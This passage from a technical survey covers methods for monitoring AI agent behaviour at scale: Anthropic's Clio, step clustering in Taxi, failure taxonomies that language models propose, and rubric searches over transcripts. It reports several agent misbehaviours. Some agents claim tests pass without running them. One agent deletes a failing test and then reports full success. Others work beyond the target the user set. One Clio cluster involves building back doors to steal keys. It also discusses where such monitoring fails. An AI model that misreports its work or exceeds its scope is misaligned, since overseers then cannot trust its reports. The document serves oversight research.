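Many tools show clusters as patches of dots on a two-dimensional map. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP make these maps by reducing the hundreds of numbers that represent each run to two, in a way that tends to keep close neighbors together. They can't preserve all the other distances, so a wide gap on the map doesn't necessarily mean that two groups of runs are very different.

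Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map can't show how strongly the data cluster, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is always 1 between two runs in the same cluster and 100 between two runs in different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 10, so the silhouette score is (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.9. After adding 10,000 to each squared distance, the distances are about 100.0 and 100.5 and the score falls to 0.005, but t-SNE can still draw the same two separate clusters.

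Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't place one point far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often landed inside ordinary clusters. On a t-SNE map, the bizarre run from the earlier example could look normal.

Redrawing a map of the embeddings is a weak check on whether its clusters are real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers change from one map to the next on some datasets, while on others the maps are extremely stable even though they fit noise. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts still commonly read distances between clusters off these maps, despite years of warnings from researchers.

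It is safer to compute the clusters from the full embeddings and use the map only for browsing. Some HDBSCAN pipelines, including the chatbot and automotive ones above, cluster UMAP's output instead. The automotive system keeps 15 numbers per item, which should distort the data less than keeping two would, but any remaining distortion can affect the clusters.

### Clio, stage by stage

Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues presented in 2024, combines k-means with language models that write the descriptions. Anthropic built it to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. A small model writes a description, or facet, of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. An embedding model turns each facet into 768 numbers, and k-means uses these numbers to group the facets.

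The number of clusters depends on the size of the sample and can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. To protect privacy, Clio also discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, but this rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's safety investigators.

A larger model then names each cluster after reading 50 randomly chosen members and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to the cluster's center. The comparison helps it avoid a name that would fit nearby clusters equally well. To avoid vague names, *The Collaboration Tax* instead forbids words such as "verify", "share" and "communicate".

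A label based on a small sample of a cluster can overlook a minority of its members. If 5% of the members failed for a different reason, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). *Semantic Feature Analysis* labels each cluster from only three runs, and a random sample of three would include none of that 5% 86% of the time. Sampling the members nearest the center, as some systems do, probably misses these members more often than random sampling, because unusual members tend to lie at the edge.

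Thousands of named clusters are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions and uses k-means to form neighborhoods of about 40 clusters, since the full list might not fit into a model's input. A model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, removes duplicates across neighborhoods, and assigns every cluster to a parent. It then renames the parents to match what they actually received. Clio repeats this until the top level is small enough, with each level smaller than the last by the same factor:

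factor = (top clusters / base clusters)^(1 / (levels − 1))

If a three-level hierarchy has 1,000 clusters at the base and 10 at the top, the number of clusters is multiplied by (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 1/10 at each step up, so the middle level has about 100.

In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put the chat in a base cluster on technical guidance for developing language models. The cluster above it covered machine learning algorithms, and the top one was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That top cluster also included a question about what is "epistemologically real", so a label at that level gives almost no information about the chats under it.

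Finally, UMAP draws the map for Clio's interface. The map has no effect on the clusters.

Writing the summaries, the first stage, accounts for $45.00 of the estimated $48.81 cost of processing 100,000 conversations. Naming the clusters costs $3.75 and building the hierarchy costs $0.06. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation.

Clio is best at finding patterns that look harmless in any single conversation. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation.

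Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't reliably find rare behavior, such as a single conversation involving extreme misuse. K-means will usually place such a conversation in the nearest large cluster, whose label, based on 50 members, is unlikely to reflect it. If the conversation gets its own cluster, Clio removes that cluster for being below the minimum size. They also warn that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent.

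### From chats to agent sessions

Anthropic has since applied the same tool to agents. In its February 2026 analysis of tool calls, it had Claude rate each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings within each cluster. One of the riskiest clusters, with an average risk of 6.0, involved building hidden back doors to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many such calls came from safety tests, but it couldn't confirm this because it saw each call in isolation.

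Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and clustered the reasons work stopped during them. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 12% were to request missing credentials or access. When people interrupted Claude, they most often wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

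By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside research groups design studies with it. One of them, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. METR's early results suggest that newer models save developers more time than older ones. The groups saw only cluster descriptions and counts, so they couldn't check a suspicious category against the conversations in it. They could test their questions on WildChat beforehand, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

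The tool still runs k-means on summaries, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the resulting problems. Small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one behavior across several clusters, and a small cluster can contain several behaviors. Each conversation gets only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Running the tool twice on the same data produces different clusters. The appendix recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to see what each category contains.

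The appendix also warns against questions that presuppose a fault. If a prompt asks what the assistant did wrong and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The cluster labels then exaggerate the fault further, so a correct answer without a caveat may end up under "overconfidence". Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 assignments to topic clusters by hand and found that about 3% didn't clearly belong. But Anthropic says nobody should cite those figures for clusters of model behavior, which evaluators of agents usually want.

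### Taxi: clustering the steps themselves

Clio's method requires a model to read every record, which becomes expensive with long agent runs. Taxi, the system Dar describes, avoids this by embedding and clustering the steps directly. It runs an embedding model on every step but calls a text-writing model only to name clusters and guide the analysis. Dar reports that it handles millions of steps with modest resources.

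Taxi stores the runs, their steps and the embeddings in a shared database. Tools built on the database query the data and edit clusters, and coding agents follow short instruction documents on how to use these tools for a given job. People using the web interface and scheduled agents work from the same data. Each project has a taxonomy, which is a tree of named clusters, and Taxi numbers every version of it so that old results remain readable.

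The simple version produces a single level of clusters. Taxi runs k-means once over all the steps, has a language model name each cluster from a few steps near its center, and publishes the result. Nobody checks whether the steps in a cluster belong together before the model names it, and the model writes each name without access to the other names. New steps later join the cluster with the nearest center.

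In the more careful version, a coding agent treats each clustering as a proposal and works through a loop:

1. **Explore.** The agent counts the steps, reads a random sample and lists the distinctive words in the collection.
2. **Propose.** It runs k-means, often with 8 to 30 clusters at the top level.
3. **Examine.** For each cluster, it reads steps near the center, steps at the edge and a varied selection of others.
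4. **Revise.** It splits a cluster if the edge steps show a different activity from the central ones. It merges two clusters if they cover the same theme, which Taxi flags when their centers have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.
5. **Name.** Only when membership is settled does it name the clusters, all together, so that the names contrast and have the same level of detail.
6. **Publish.** Taxi saves the new tree and assigns every step to it.

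Reading the edge steps is probably the most valuable part, because a mixed cluster can look coherent at its center. But with no score to optimize, the result depends on the agent's judgment. Dar says the loop improves precision substantially but gives no measurement.

The coding agent can define some of the tree's clusters by text patterns instead of embeddings, because agents produce a lot of standard text, such as tool names and error messages. In the run about 29 February, the pattern "command not found" would catch step 4 exactly, while an embedding might place it among other steps about testing. Steps that match no pattern can stay unassigned. A third, experimental option uses a decision model that needs little compute. It chooses among written category definitions, or selects "none of these", without generating text.

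Taxi's clusters can also be used to compare the order of events. Dar took 10,515 runs by four agents reviewing security warnings and replaced each step with its cluster, so he could count how often one behavior followed another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often went straight from recovering from one error to recovering from the next. Dar built two quite different taxonomies of these steps, one from text patterns and one partly from embeddings.

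Five cases from live use give an idea of what step clusters can uncover:

- **Broken search tool:** a cluster of searches that found nothing led to a tool that treated valid search patterns as if they had no matches.
- **Work outside the task:** agents had investigated things beyond the target that the user had explicitly set.
- **Repeated lookup:** many runs had worked out the same unchanging fact about the infrastructure from scratch, at a cost of thousands of steps.
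- **Missing program:** agents had repeatedly tried to use a tool that nobody had installed, then given up.
- **Expired credential:** failures across many unrelated runs came from a single revoked access token.

The broken search tool is the best argument for clustering. It returned "no matches found" instead of an error, the agents tried other approaches, and many still finished their tasks. Neither a pass rate nor a search for error messages would have revealed the fault. A search for common error messages might well have found the expired credential and the missing program without clustering.

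Dar calls these cases anecdotal, and they come from users of a system built by his own company, Rival. He doesn't report how many clusters those users examined without finding a problem, or how many faults they missed. Most of the cases came from the flat version, so they provide little evidence for the more elaborate loop.

Long steps remain hard to cluster because blocks of code can outweigh the relevant text. A published taxonomy can also go out of date. With k-means, a new kind of failure still has a nearest center, so Taxi will assign it to an existing category until someone revises the taxonomy.

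### Many attempts at one prompt

Clustering steps is easier when all the runs respond to the same prompt. Semantic step clustering, a method from January 2026, uses this to compare about 1,000 chains of thought that one model wrote for the same question. It splits each chain into short pieces and groups pieces that make the same point, such as "2 divides the product" and "the product is even". Each chain becomes a path through the clusters, much like the sequences of behaviors in Taxi.

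The grouping starts with every piece in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It allows a merge only if every pair of pieces in the new cluster has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. A language model then judges the borderline cases. An earlier version merged any two pieces that were similar enough, and it produced clusters full of unrelated ideas because of chaining, in which each piece is similar to the next but the first and last are unrelated.

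On six puzzles, these clusters reduced the chains of thought to about a thirty-fifth of their original size. A method using the clusters predicted how often a partly written chain would go on to a correct answer about as well as Gemini 3 Pro did with 20 full chains to consult. The same method did considerably worse without the clusters. No method was very accurate, though, and always guessing 50% beat several of them.

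A fixed prompt helps because every run shares the same subject, vocabulary and facts. The runs then differ mostly in how the model approached the problem, and also in wording, so distance between embeddings comes closer to measuring behavior. In a collection that mixes tasks, the differences between tasks can hide these differences. Dar found that two different models working on the same security warning behaved more alike than one model working on two different warnings.

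Benchmarks that repeat each task offer the same advantage, and *Divergent Paths* uses it by clustering each task's steps separately. But ten attempts per task are far fewer than a thousand. Clusters from separate tasks also have to be matched with each other. If an agent skips its tests in forty projects, analyzing each project separately will produce forty small clusters, and someone has to recognize that they contain the same behavior.

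## Grouping runs by having a language model propose the categories

A written description can bring those forty small clusters together. "The agent changed code without running the tests" can apply to runs in any project. Some discovery methods therefore define each category by a sentence or two of text. A language model reads a run, or a summary of it, and judges whether the description fits, without using distances between embeddings.

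Most of these methods go through four steps:

1. **Summarize.** A model describes each run in free text.
2. **Propose.** A program shuffles the summaries into batches that fit into one prompt, and a model lists the patterns that recur in each batch.
3. **Merge.** A model combines the lists and removes duplicates.
4. **Check.** A model compares every run with the final list and records which categories fit.

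Without shuffling, a batch might contain only one kind of task, and the model would probably propose categories about that task. The final check makes it possible to count how often a pattern occurs. A pattern that came up in nine out of ten batches could still be rare if it occurred only once or twice in each.

A run can fit several categories or none, unlike in k-means, because each description is a separate yes-or-no question. The failed date repair from the earlier examples fits both "reported passing tests without running any" and "followed a general rule and missed an exception". Runs that fit no category are worth reading, as are those that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned.

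### Fifteen patterns in desktop software

*Gym-Anything*, whose blind summaries were described earlier, applied these steps to 701 passing and 2,280 failing runs by Gemini 3 Flash. The batches mixed runs from different programs, and the researchers told the model not to name any program or screen element in its patterns. Merging left 15 patterns. A model then compared each summary with all 15 and could tag a single step with more than one pattern.

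| Pattern | Measure | Failed runs | Passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | Average share of steps | 78% | 39% |
| Tool pivoting | Share of runs | 38% | 19% |
| Verification checks | Share of runs | 70% | 91% |
| Saving or exporting work | Share of runs | 33% | 52% |

Tool pivoting means the agent gives up on the graphical interface and switches to the command line or another tool. It was twice as common in failed runs as in passed ones, but agents mostly switch tools after something has gone wrong, so pivoting may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Saving was more common in passed runs partly because those agents reached the end of the task. A pattern is also more likely to appear at least once in a long run, and many failed runs on the benchmark's hardest tasks continued to the step limit.

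The ban on program names produced patterns that apply to any software, but it also made some of them very general. For example, exploring the interface took up about 70% of the steps in both failed and passed runs, which is unsurprising for an agent that works by clicking through menus. The method's last step also relied on the summaries, so if a summary left out a verification check, the run was counted as having none.

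### Telling the model what to group by

The scheme goes back to Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, who called it propose, assign and select. The analyst states a goal, such as grouping complaints by what the writer disliked. A model reads the goal and a sample of the texts and proposes eight or so descriptions, then does the same with other samples until there are 30 to 50. A smaller model answers yes or no for every pair of text and description. Finally, an optimizer selects K descriptions so that each text fits about one of them. If a text fits m of the selected descriptions, its penalty is

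penalty = 1 if m = 0, and λ(m − 1) otherwise

λ sets how heavily overlap is penalized and was usually 0.5. The optimizer looks for the selection with the lowest total penalty. The table shows the results of a model checking four invented runs against four candidate categories. Three of the runs appeared in the section on summaries, and in the fourth an agent paid for a flight with the wrong credit card.

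| Candidate category | Date repair | Payment form | Sales tax | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported passing tests without running any | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Followed a general rule and missed an exception | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paid with the wrong card | No | No | No | Yes |
| Made an avoidable mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With K = 3, the optimizer picks the first three categories. Only the date repair fits two of them, so the total penalty is 0.5. With K = 2, the first two categories would have a penalty of 1.5, because the date repair fits both and the flight fits neither. Pairing "paid with the wrong card" with "made an avoidable mistake" gives the lowest penalty, 0.5, because the second category covers every run, even though it is useless.

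Rewarding coverage therefore favors vague categories when K is too small. The overlap penalty discourages them, but it also penalizes placing the date repair in two categories, even though both fit. Setting λ to zero would fix that but would also remove the penalty on the vague category. For agent runs it seems better to skip the optimizer, let categories overlap, and have a person remove the vague ones.

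Wang and colleagues compared their written categories with k-means on embeddings. They mixed texts from known groups and used F1 to measure how well each method recovered the groups. When the goal was to group by topic, their method did about as well as k-means on three collections. On a fourth, it scored 71 against 82 for k-means, mainly because it had merged animals and plants into "biology".

Embedding models did badly when the goal was to group texts by something other than topic. The method scored 76 at grouping news articles by location, while the best embedding model scored 55. The method scored 97 at grouping synthetic texts by language, while two embedding models scored 27 and 25, no better than chance. One of those two was built to take instructions and had been told the goal. People who analyze agent runs also usually want to group by something other than topic. However, the method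 scored only 31 at grouping by writing style, or 45 when GPT-4 proposed the categories.

### Does the list depend on the prompt?

A model may propose different categories if the analyst rewords the prompt or shuffles the batches differently. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) deal with the wording by using several prompts and reconciling the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro first explains what went wrong in each recorded robot failure, based on images from before and after it. OpenAI's o4-mini then groups the explanations several times, using a rephrased prompt and choosing the number of categories each time. In a further pass, it merges these candidate taxonomies into one, then assigns each explanation to the categories that fit and flags any that fit none as outliers.

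The researchers tested this on RoboFail, a set of robot failures in kitchen tasks, for which experts had defined eight failure modes. A model scored the similarity S between each discovered category i and each expert mode j from 0 to 1. From these scores they computed two averages, where L is the number of discovered categories and N is 8:

precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

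Precision is low if some categories don't match any expert mode well, and coverage is low if some expert modes have no good match among the categories. The combined score is their harmonic mean. BERTopic, the comparison method, clusters embeddings and describes each cluster by its keywords.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic, with a language model describing the clusters | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
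| One prompt (average of four) | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Several prompts, reconciled | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

A single prompt did slightly worse than clustering embeddings and having a language model describe the clusters. The whole advantage came from reconciling several attempts, so an analyst who runs one prompt once may gain nothing over k-means. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only eight expert modes and the judge was a language model. A coverage of 1.000 also doesn't mean that each category contains the right failures.

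Gupta and colleagues compared two ways of assigning explanations to the finished categories. Assignment by o4-mini reached an F1 of 85.5%, while choosing the category with the most similar embedding reached 32.4%. Because both methods used the same categories, this is the best evidence that having a model read the descriptions works better than comparing embeddings.

Errors in the explanations carry over into every later step. A model judged that the explanations agreed with the experts' for 76% of simulated failures but only 57% of real-robot failures. Reconciling the results of different prompts can't correct a wrong explanation, because every prompt starts from the same explanations.

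The categories were useful for an indoor robot that kept colliding with things. The researchers collected extra training data around the kinds of obstacles the categories named, such as blank walls and thin objects, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data from all over the building reduced it only to 34%. Collecting data wherever the robot had crashed might have worked as well, since those places would also have included the blank walls.

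### Does the order of the batches matter?

Order matters more when each batch revises a single list. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) builds categories this way from wrong answers to benchmark questions. Most of these are single answers, which are much shorter than agent runs. For each one, a model receives the question, any reference answer and any correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and gives the first major error a short label.

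The next stage uses only the labels, in batches of up to 500. A model proposes categories from the first batch and revises them with each later batch, keeping at most 25, then reviews the final list. It then assigns every error to a category and can split large categories in the same way.

The first batch could have an outsized influence because later prompts start from its categories. To address this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt the list twice, once with a larger sample and reworded prompts, and once with a smaller sample and a smaller model. They compared the lists by hand and found no significant gaps. This result is reassuring about common errors, but such a check is unlikely to show whether the list keeps rare ones.

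The ErrorMap method produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error categories, from 7,049 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. The categories cover 95.2% of the errors. The second most common is leaving out something the question required, which researchers had rarely studied. On three benchmarks meant to require hard reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were more often slips in arithmetic, counting or completeness.

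Labeling only the first major error assigns each failure one cause, so the counts are easy to add up. This works better for short answers than for agent runs, because an agent can recover from an early mistake and fail fifty steps later for another reason.

### Stock categories

The most common category in ErrorAtlas is "Logical Reasoning Error", defined as failing "in logical inference, deduction, or applying correct reasoning steps". This definition gives a developer little to act on. Language models have presumably seen many lists of AI failures in training, and they tend to propose categories such as "poor planning" regardless of the data. When a model described the BERTopic clusters of kitchen failures, it named two of them "Robot planning failures" and "Flawed robot plans".

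Instructions only partly stop the model from using stock category names. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues forbid categories called "Other", "General" or "Miscellaneous". However, they also ask for names that refer to a general skill, so a mistake about anatomy goes under "Factual Error". This keeps the subject of the question out of the categories but pushes the model toward stock names.

Another approach is to build a separate list of categories for each agent system from its own runs. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdaMAST. Its predecessor, MAST, is a fixed list of 14 failure modes that researchers drew up from annotated runs by teams of agents. AdaMAST sets only three headings in advance, based on where a repair would be made: the software around the agents, the role of one agent, or knowledge of the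 subject. A model identifies the agents' roles, proposes categories under each heading, discards those without evidence in the runs, and then merges duplicates. Over 203 uses, the median list shrank from 24 categories to 20.

The categories a model proposes differ between kinds of task, which suggests that it isn't only repeating a stock list. Cemri and colleagues compared six lists from different kinds of task by Jaccard overlap, the number of shared categories divided by the number of distinct ones. The average overlap was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 categories would have if they shared five. When they reduced each list to general types of failure, such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 0.50. So the lists share many of the familiar types but differ in the details, which developers need.

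Some of that difference could be chance, because a model may name the same failure differently on two occasions. Building several lists for the same system would show how often this happens. The researchers built four lists for a set of mathematics problems, from 5, 10, 20 and 40 runs, and these varied in length, with 13, 17, 16 and 21 categories respectively.

It is also unclear how much tailored categories help in practice. In one experiment, coding agents paused to check their work against a list of failures. The percentages are the share of 50 software repair tasks the agents solved, and Claude Code's are averaged over three attempts.

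| What the agent checked against | SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 64.0% |
| Its own free-form reflections | 60% | – |
| MAST's 14 fixed categories | 68% | 67.3% |
| Categories from its own runs | 70% | 70.7% |

For SWE-agent, the last two rows differ by a single task. Having a list clearly helped that agent, but tailoring the list added little. In another experiment, a model used failure categories to pick the best of five attempts at command-line tasks. For one agent, the model did slightly better with categories from olympiad mathematics (74.2%) than with categories made for command-line tasks (73.0%). Cemri and colleagues explain that the model relied mostly on other signals, such as the length of the run. Better scores are therefore weak evidence that the categories describe what went wrong.

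### Overlapping categories and doubtful matches

Two category descriptions can be so similar that a model could put the same failure under either. ErrorAtlas has both "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Incomplete Reasoning", and the count for each depends on how the model separates them. Its prompts forbid overlapping categories, but some overlaps become apparent only when the model applies the descriptions.

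Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the assignments by giving a second model an error and two categories, the assigned one and another chosen at random. The second model chose the assigned one 92% of the time. The test is easy because guessing would score 50% and, with 17 categories, the category most similar to the assigned one is the alternative in only one of sixteen trials on average.

AdaMAST has a stricter check. Four models label the same five runs, set aside earlier, and a program computes Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. If the average kappa is below 0.75, a model merges, adds or relabels categories, and the four try again with new runs, for up to five rounds. But the threshold applies to broad areas of failure, so two neighboring categories within one area could still be impossible to tell apart. Agreement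 also shows only that the models apply the categories consistently, as Cemri and colleagues acknowledge, so all four could be wrong in the same way.

The test of correctness used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent runs that four software engineers had labeled with 20 handwritten categories. A panel of four models labeled the runs twice, once with those categories and once with AdaMAST's. The panel's agreement with the engineers, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with the engineers' own categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's, which is surprising because the engineers had never seen AdaMAST's categories.

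The comparison doesn't test the individual categories, because the researchers first mapped both lists to three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system). The 0.682 also depends on a lenient rule, under which a label counted if any one of the four models gave it. When at least two models had to give the label, kappa for AdaMAST's list fell to 0.500. A fuller procedure, in which the models had to quote evidence and then discuss their labels, raised it to 0.725 under the two-model rule.

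People don't agree perfectly on written categories either. Six people built most of the taxonomy in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* by sorting descriptions of agents from research papers into 10 broad actions and 46 specific ones. Two of them then independently labeled 20 new sentences, with a kappa of 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the specific ones. The kappa between a model and one of the two people was 0.74 for the broad actions and 0.71 for the specific ones, so the model did about as well as a second person on the specific actions. However, 20 sentences is a very small test, and a sentence from a paper is much easier to label than a long run.

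Another problem is that a model given a list made up entirely of failures tends to find them, even in successful runs. When Cemri and colleagues checked 85 attempts at command-line tasks, the median successful run matched three failure categories and the median failed run matched four. In another test, a model predicted whether runs had succeeded. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when it first had to go through the list category by category. It found real mistakes and predicted failure, even when the agent had gone on to succeed. Anyone who counts failure categories should therefore count them in passed runs too, as *Gym-Anything* does.

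### Cost and decision models

Proposing categories takes few model calls. AdaMAST, for example, uses 17 to draft its list, before repairs and checks. The steps that take the most compute are those in which a model reads every run or summary. With 2,981 runs and 15 patterns, asking about each run-pattern pair separately would take 44,715 calls, so *Gym-Anything* asks about all 15 patterns at once. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues estimate that their method costs about as much as running the benchmark.

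Changing the list also takes a lot of work. After an edit to k-means clusters, a program only has to recompute some distances, but after an edit to a written category, a model has to reread the runs. People take even longer than a model. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* reports that its taxonomy took the researchers more than 54 hours.

Dar is trying to bring the cost down far enough to judge single steps. Taxi's experimental builder creates the categories with the low-cost decision model described earlier, which gives each possible answer a probability. A language model steps in only to write descriptions. The builder reads steps in random order, one batch at a time, and the decision model assigns each step to an existing category or to "new behavior". After every batch it answers four kinds of questions about the steps so far:

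| Question | Possible edit |
|---|---|
| **Fits:** does the description match the steps in the category? | Rewrite the description |
| **Mixed:** does the category contain more than one behavior? | Split it |
| **Overlap:** do the steps in two categories fit both equally well? | Merge them |
| **Uncovered:** do the leftover steps share a behavior that has no category? | Add one |

Taxi makes only the few edits with the highest probabilities. It keeps a split only if the decision model can tell the new parts apart, which addresses the problem of overlapping descriptions. The analyst sets limits on the size of categories but not their number. Taxi prioritizes splitting categories with too large a share of the steps and drops those with too small a share, so it can lose a rare behavior, as HDBSCAN can with its minimum cluster size.

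Building stops once the number of categories has held steady for a few batches and the latest batch has added none. The decision model then reassigns every step, because the categories may have changed since the early steps were assigned. This removes the effect of order on the assignments, though the categories may still depend on which steps came first.

Dar tried the builder on the runs in which four agents reviewed security warnings. The decision model scored 11,760 steps for local mistakes, which took under five minutes. From the 594 highest-scoring steps, the builder made 28 categories in about eight minutes. Dar hid file names and programming languages from the scorer and told the builder not to group by type of vulnerability, code project or language. The 28 categories fall into four families:

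| Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool arguments | 8.7 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Repeating a call unchanged | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Drawing a conclusion from a failed or empty search | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Inefficient investigation | 16.8 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 27.0 |

These categories are far more specific than "poor planning". In one, an agent searches for security patterns, finds none, and takes this as proof that the code lacks a safeguard. A developer could fix that by changing what the tool returns when a search finds nothing.

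The rates are lower bounds, because the builder saw only the top 5% of the scored steps. The comparison between agents assumes that the decision model detects each agent's mistakes equally well, but it may detect more of them when an agent explains its reasoning at length. Some of the 28 categories could easily change in a second run, because they average 21 steps each. Dar has not yet tested the builder end to end. The four questions go to the same model that made the assignments, so if that model can't distinguish two behaviors, it will put them in one category and then report that the category isn't mixed.

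## Searching a collection of runs with questions in ordinary language

Categories help people who don't yet know what to look for, but they may not include a behavior that someone already suspects. That person can search for runs that show the behavior in four main ways: matching patterns in the text, comparing embeddings, having a language model apply a rubric to every run, or having a coding agent combine database queries with a language model's reading of the runs.

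The question "did the agent claim success without checking?" is a good test for all four, because the answer depends on both the agent's final message and the steps before it. Of the four invented runs in the table, the first three come from the earlier examples, and in the fourth an agent repaired a login page.

| Run | Closing message | Test results in the transcript | Claimed success without checking? |
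|---|---|---|---|
| Date repair | "The bug is gone and all tests pass." | None | Yes |
| Payment form | "Button added. The test suite is green." | None | Yes |
| Sales tax | "The tax is fixed and all tests pass." | Yes | No |
| Login page | "I couldn't run anything, so I don't know whether all tests pass." | None | No |

### Text patterns

A pattern search returns every run that contains a given piece of text. It needs no model and gives the same result every time. Searching for "all tests pass" finds the date repair run but misses the payment form run, which uses other words. It also returns the sales tax run, where the claim was true, and the login page run, where the agent made no such claim.

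A database query, usually written in SQL, can combine several patterns. Requiring that no tool result contain a test report, such as "9 passed", would remove the sales tax run. The query should not instead require that the agent never called the test program, because that would exclude the date repair run it is meant to find. The agent in that run did call pytest but got only "command not found".

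Negation is harder to handle. Dar points out that a pattern for "input is sanitized" also matches sentences explaining why a safeguard is not enough.

Patterns work much better on software-generated text because error messages and tool names hardly vary, a property Dar calls the "regularity of text". Dar used patterns alone to find how each agent's tool calls failed in his collection of security reviews. Empty searches made up 51% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, while the two Gemini models' failures came mostly from file-size limits (38–39%) and nonexistent paths (28–35%).

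### Embedding similarity

An embedding search embeds the question and ranks steps or summaries by their similarity to it. It is more likely than a pattern search to find "the test suite is green" when the question is about tests passing.

However, it can't answer the test question from single steps. Suppose the agents in the date repair and the sales tax run had both ended with exactly "All tests pass," but this was true in only one of the runs. The two messages would have identical embeddings and therefore the same rank, so no cutoff could separate them.

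Summaries can solve this by putting the claim and the missing check into one text. The earlier summary of the date repair, "Edited code without running tests, then reported that they passed", would probably rank near the top. But that summary was written in response to "What did the agent do?" The summary written in response to "Why did it fail?" included only a general rule and an exception, so a search over summaries of that kind would find nothing useful.

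The search also returns only a ranking. Every run has some similarity to the question, so the analyst has to decide how far down the list to read.

### A rubric for every run

A language model can read each run and decide whether it matches a written rubric. For the test question, the rubric might be: "Match if the closing message states or implies that the work succeeded and no earlier step produced evidence of it. Do not match if the agent admits that it couldn't check." A capable model should classify all four runs correctly if it finds the relevant steps.

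Rubrics need careful wording because, as Transluce warns, models interpret them literally. The rubric above doesn't cover an agent that ran the tests, made one more edit and never ran them again. It is also unclear on whether one test out of nine is enough.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a harder case from a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then announced that it had converted them all. A search using a rubric about missing checks could easily miss this session, since the agent had checked its work and knew about the failing test. Zhang used a rubric for "overselling success", which covers claiming success without checking as well as claiming it despite a known failure.

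Extra information can help the model judge. CAISI found that its reviewers detected shortcuts more reliably when they also received each task's intended solution.

For narrow questions, a cheaper model may be enough. Dar used the low-cost decision model described earlier on 1,546 verdicts in which an agent had called code vulnerable. He asked it whether the agent had shown how an attacker's input could reach the code or had only pointed out a risky pattern. Verdicts that showed a route were correct 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. The model's answers were therefore related to whether a verdict was correct, although most verdicts in both groups were wrong.

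### A coding agent that combines methods

A coding agent can break the question into parts and use a suitable method for each. It might first run a query to exclude runs that contain a test report. A model could then read the last few messages of each remaining run and pick out the runs where these include a claim of success. A stronger model could then read those runs in full. On the four examples, the query would exclude the sales tax run and the first model would exclude the login page run, leaving the two correct matches.

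The agent's choices can also introduce errors. This query would discard any run in which the agent tested its work once, broke it afterwards and still reported success.

### What a question costs

Applying a rubric to 10,000 runs of 100,000 tokens each means reading a billion tokens for every question. At the price assumed earlier, 25 cents per million tokens, that costs $250, and a model at ten times the price would cost $2,500. Reading a 200-token summary of each run instead takes two million tokens and costs 50 cents at the assumed price.

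A model first has to read the whole billion tokens once to write those summaries. The summaries don't reduce the reading for the first question, but ten questions would take about 1.02 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

| Search | Before the first question | Each question | Main weakness on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Nothing | No model tokens | Depends on exact wording |
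| Embeddings of steps | A billion tokens through an embedding model | A few tokens | Can't tell a true claim from a false one |
| Rubric on summaries | A billion tokens through a language model | 2 million tokens | Fails if the summary omits the missing check |
| Rubric on full runs | Nothing | A billion tokens | Cost |
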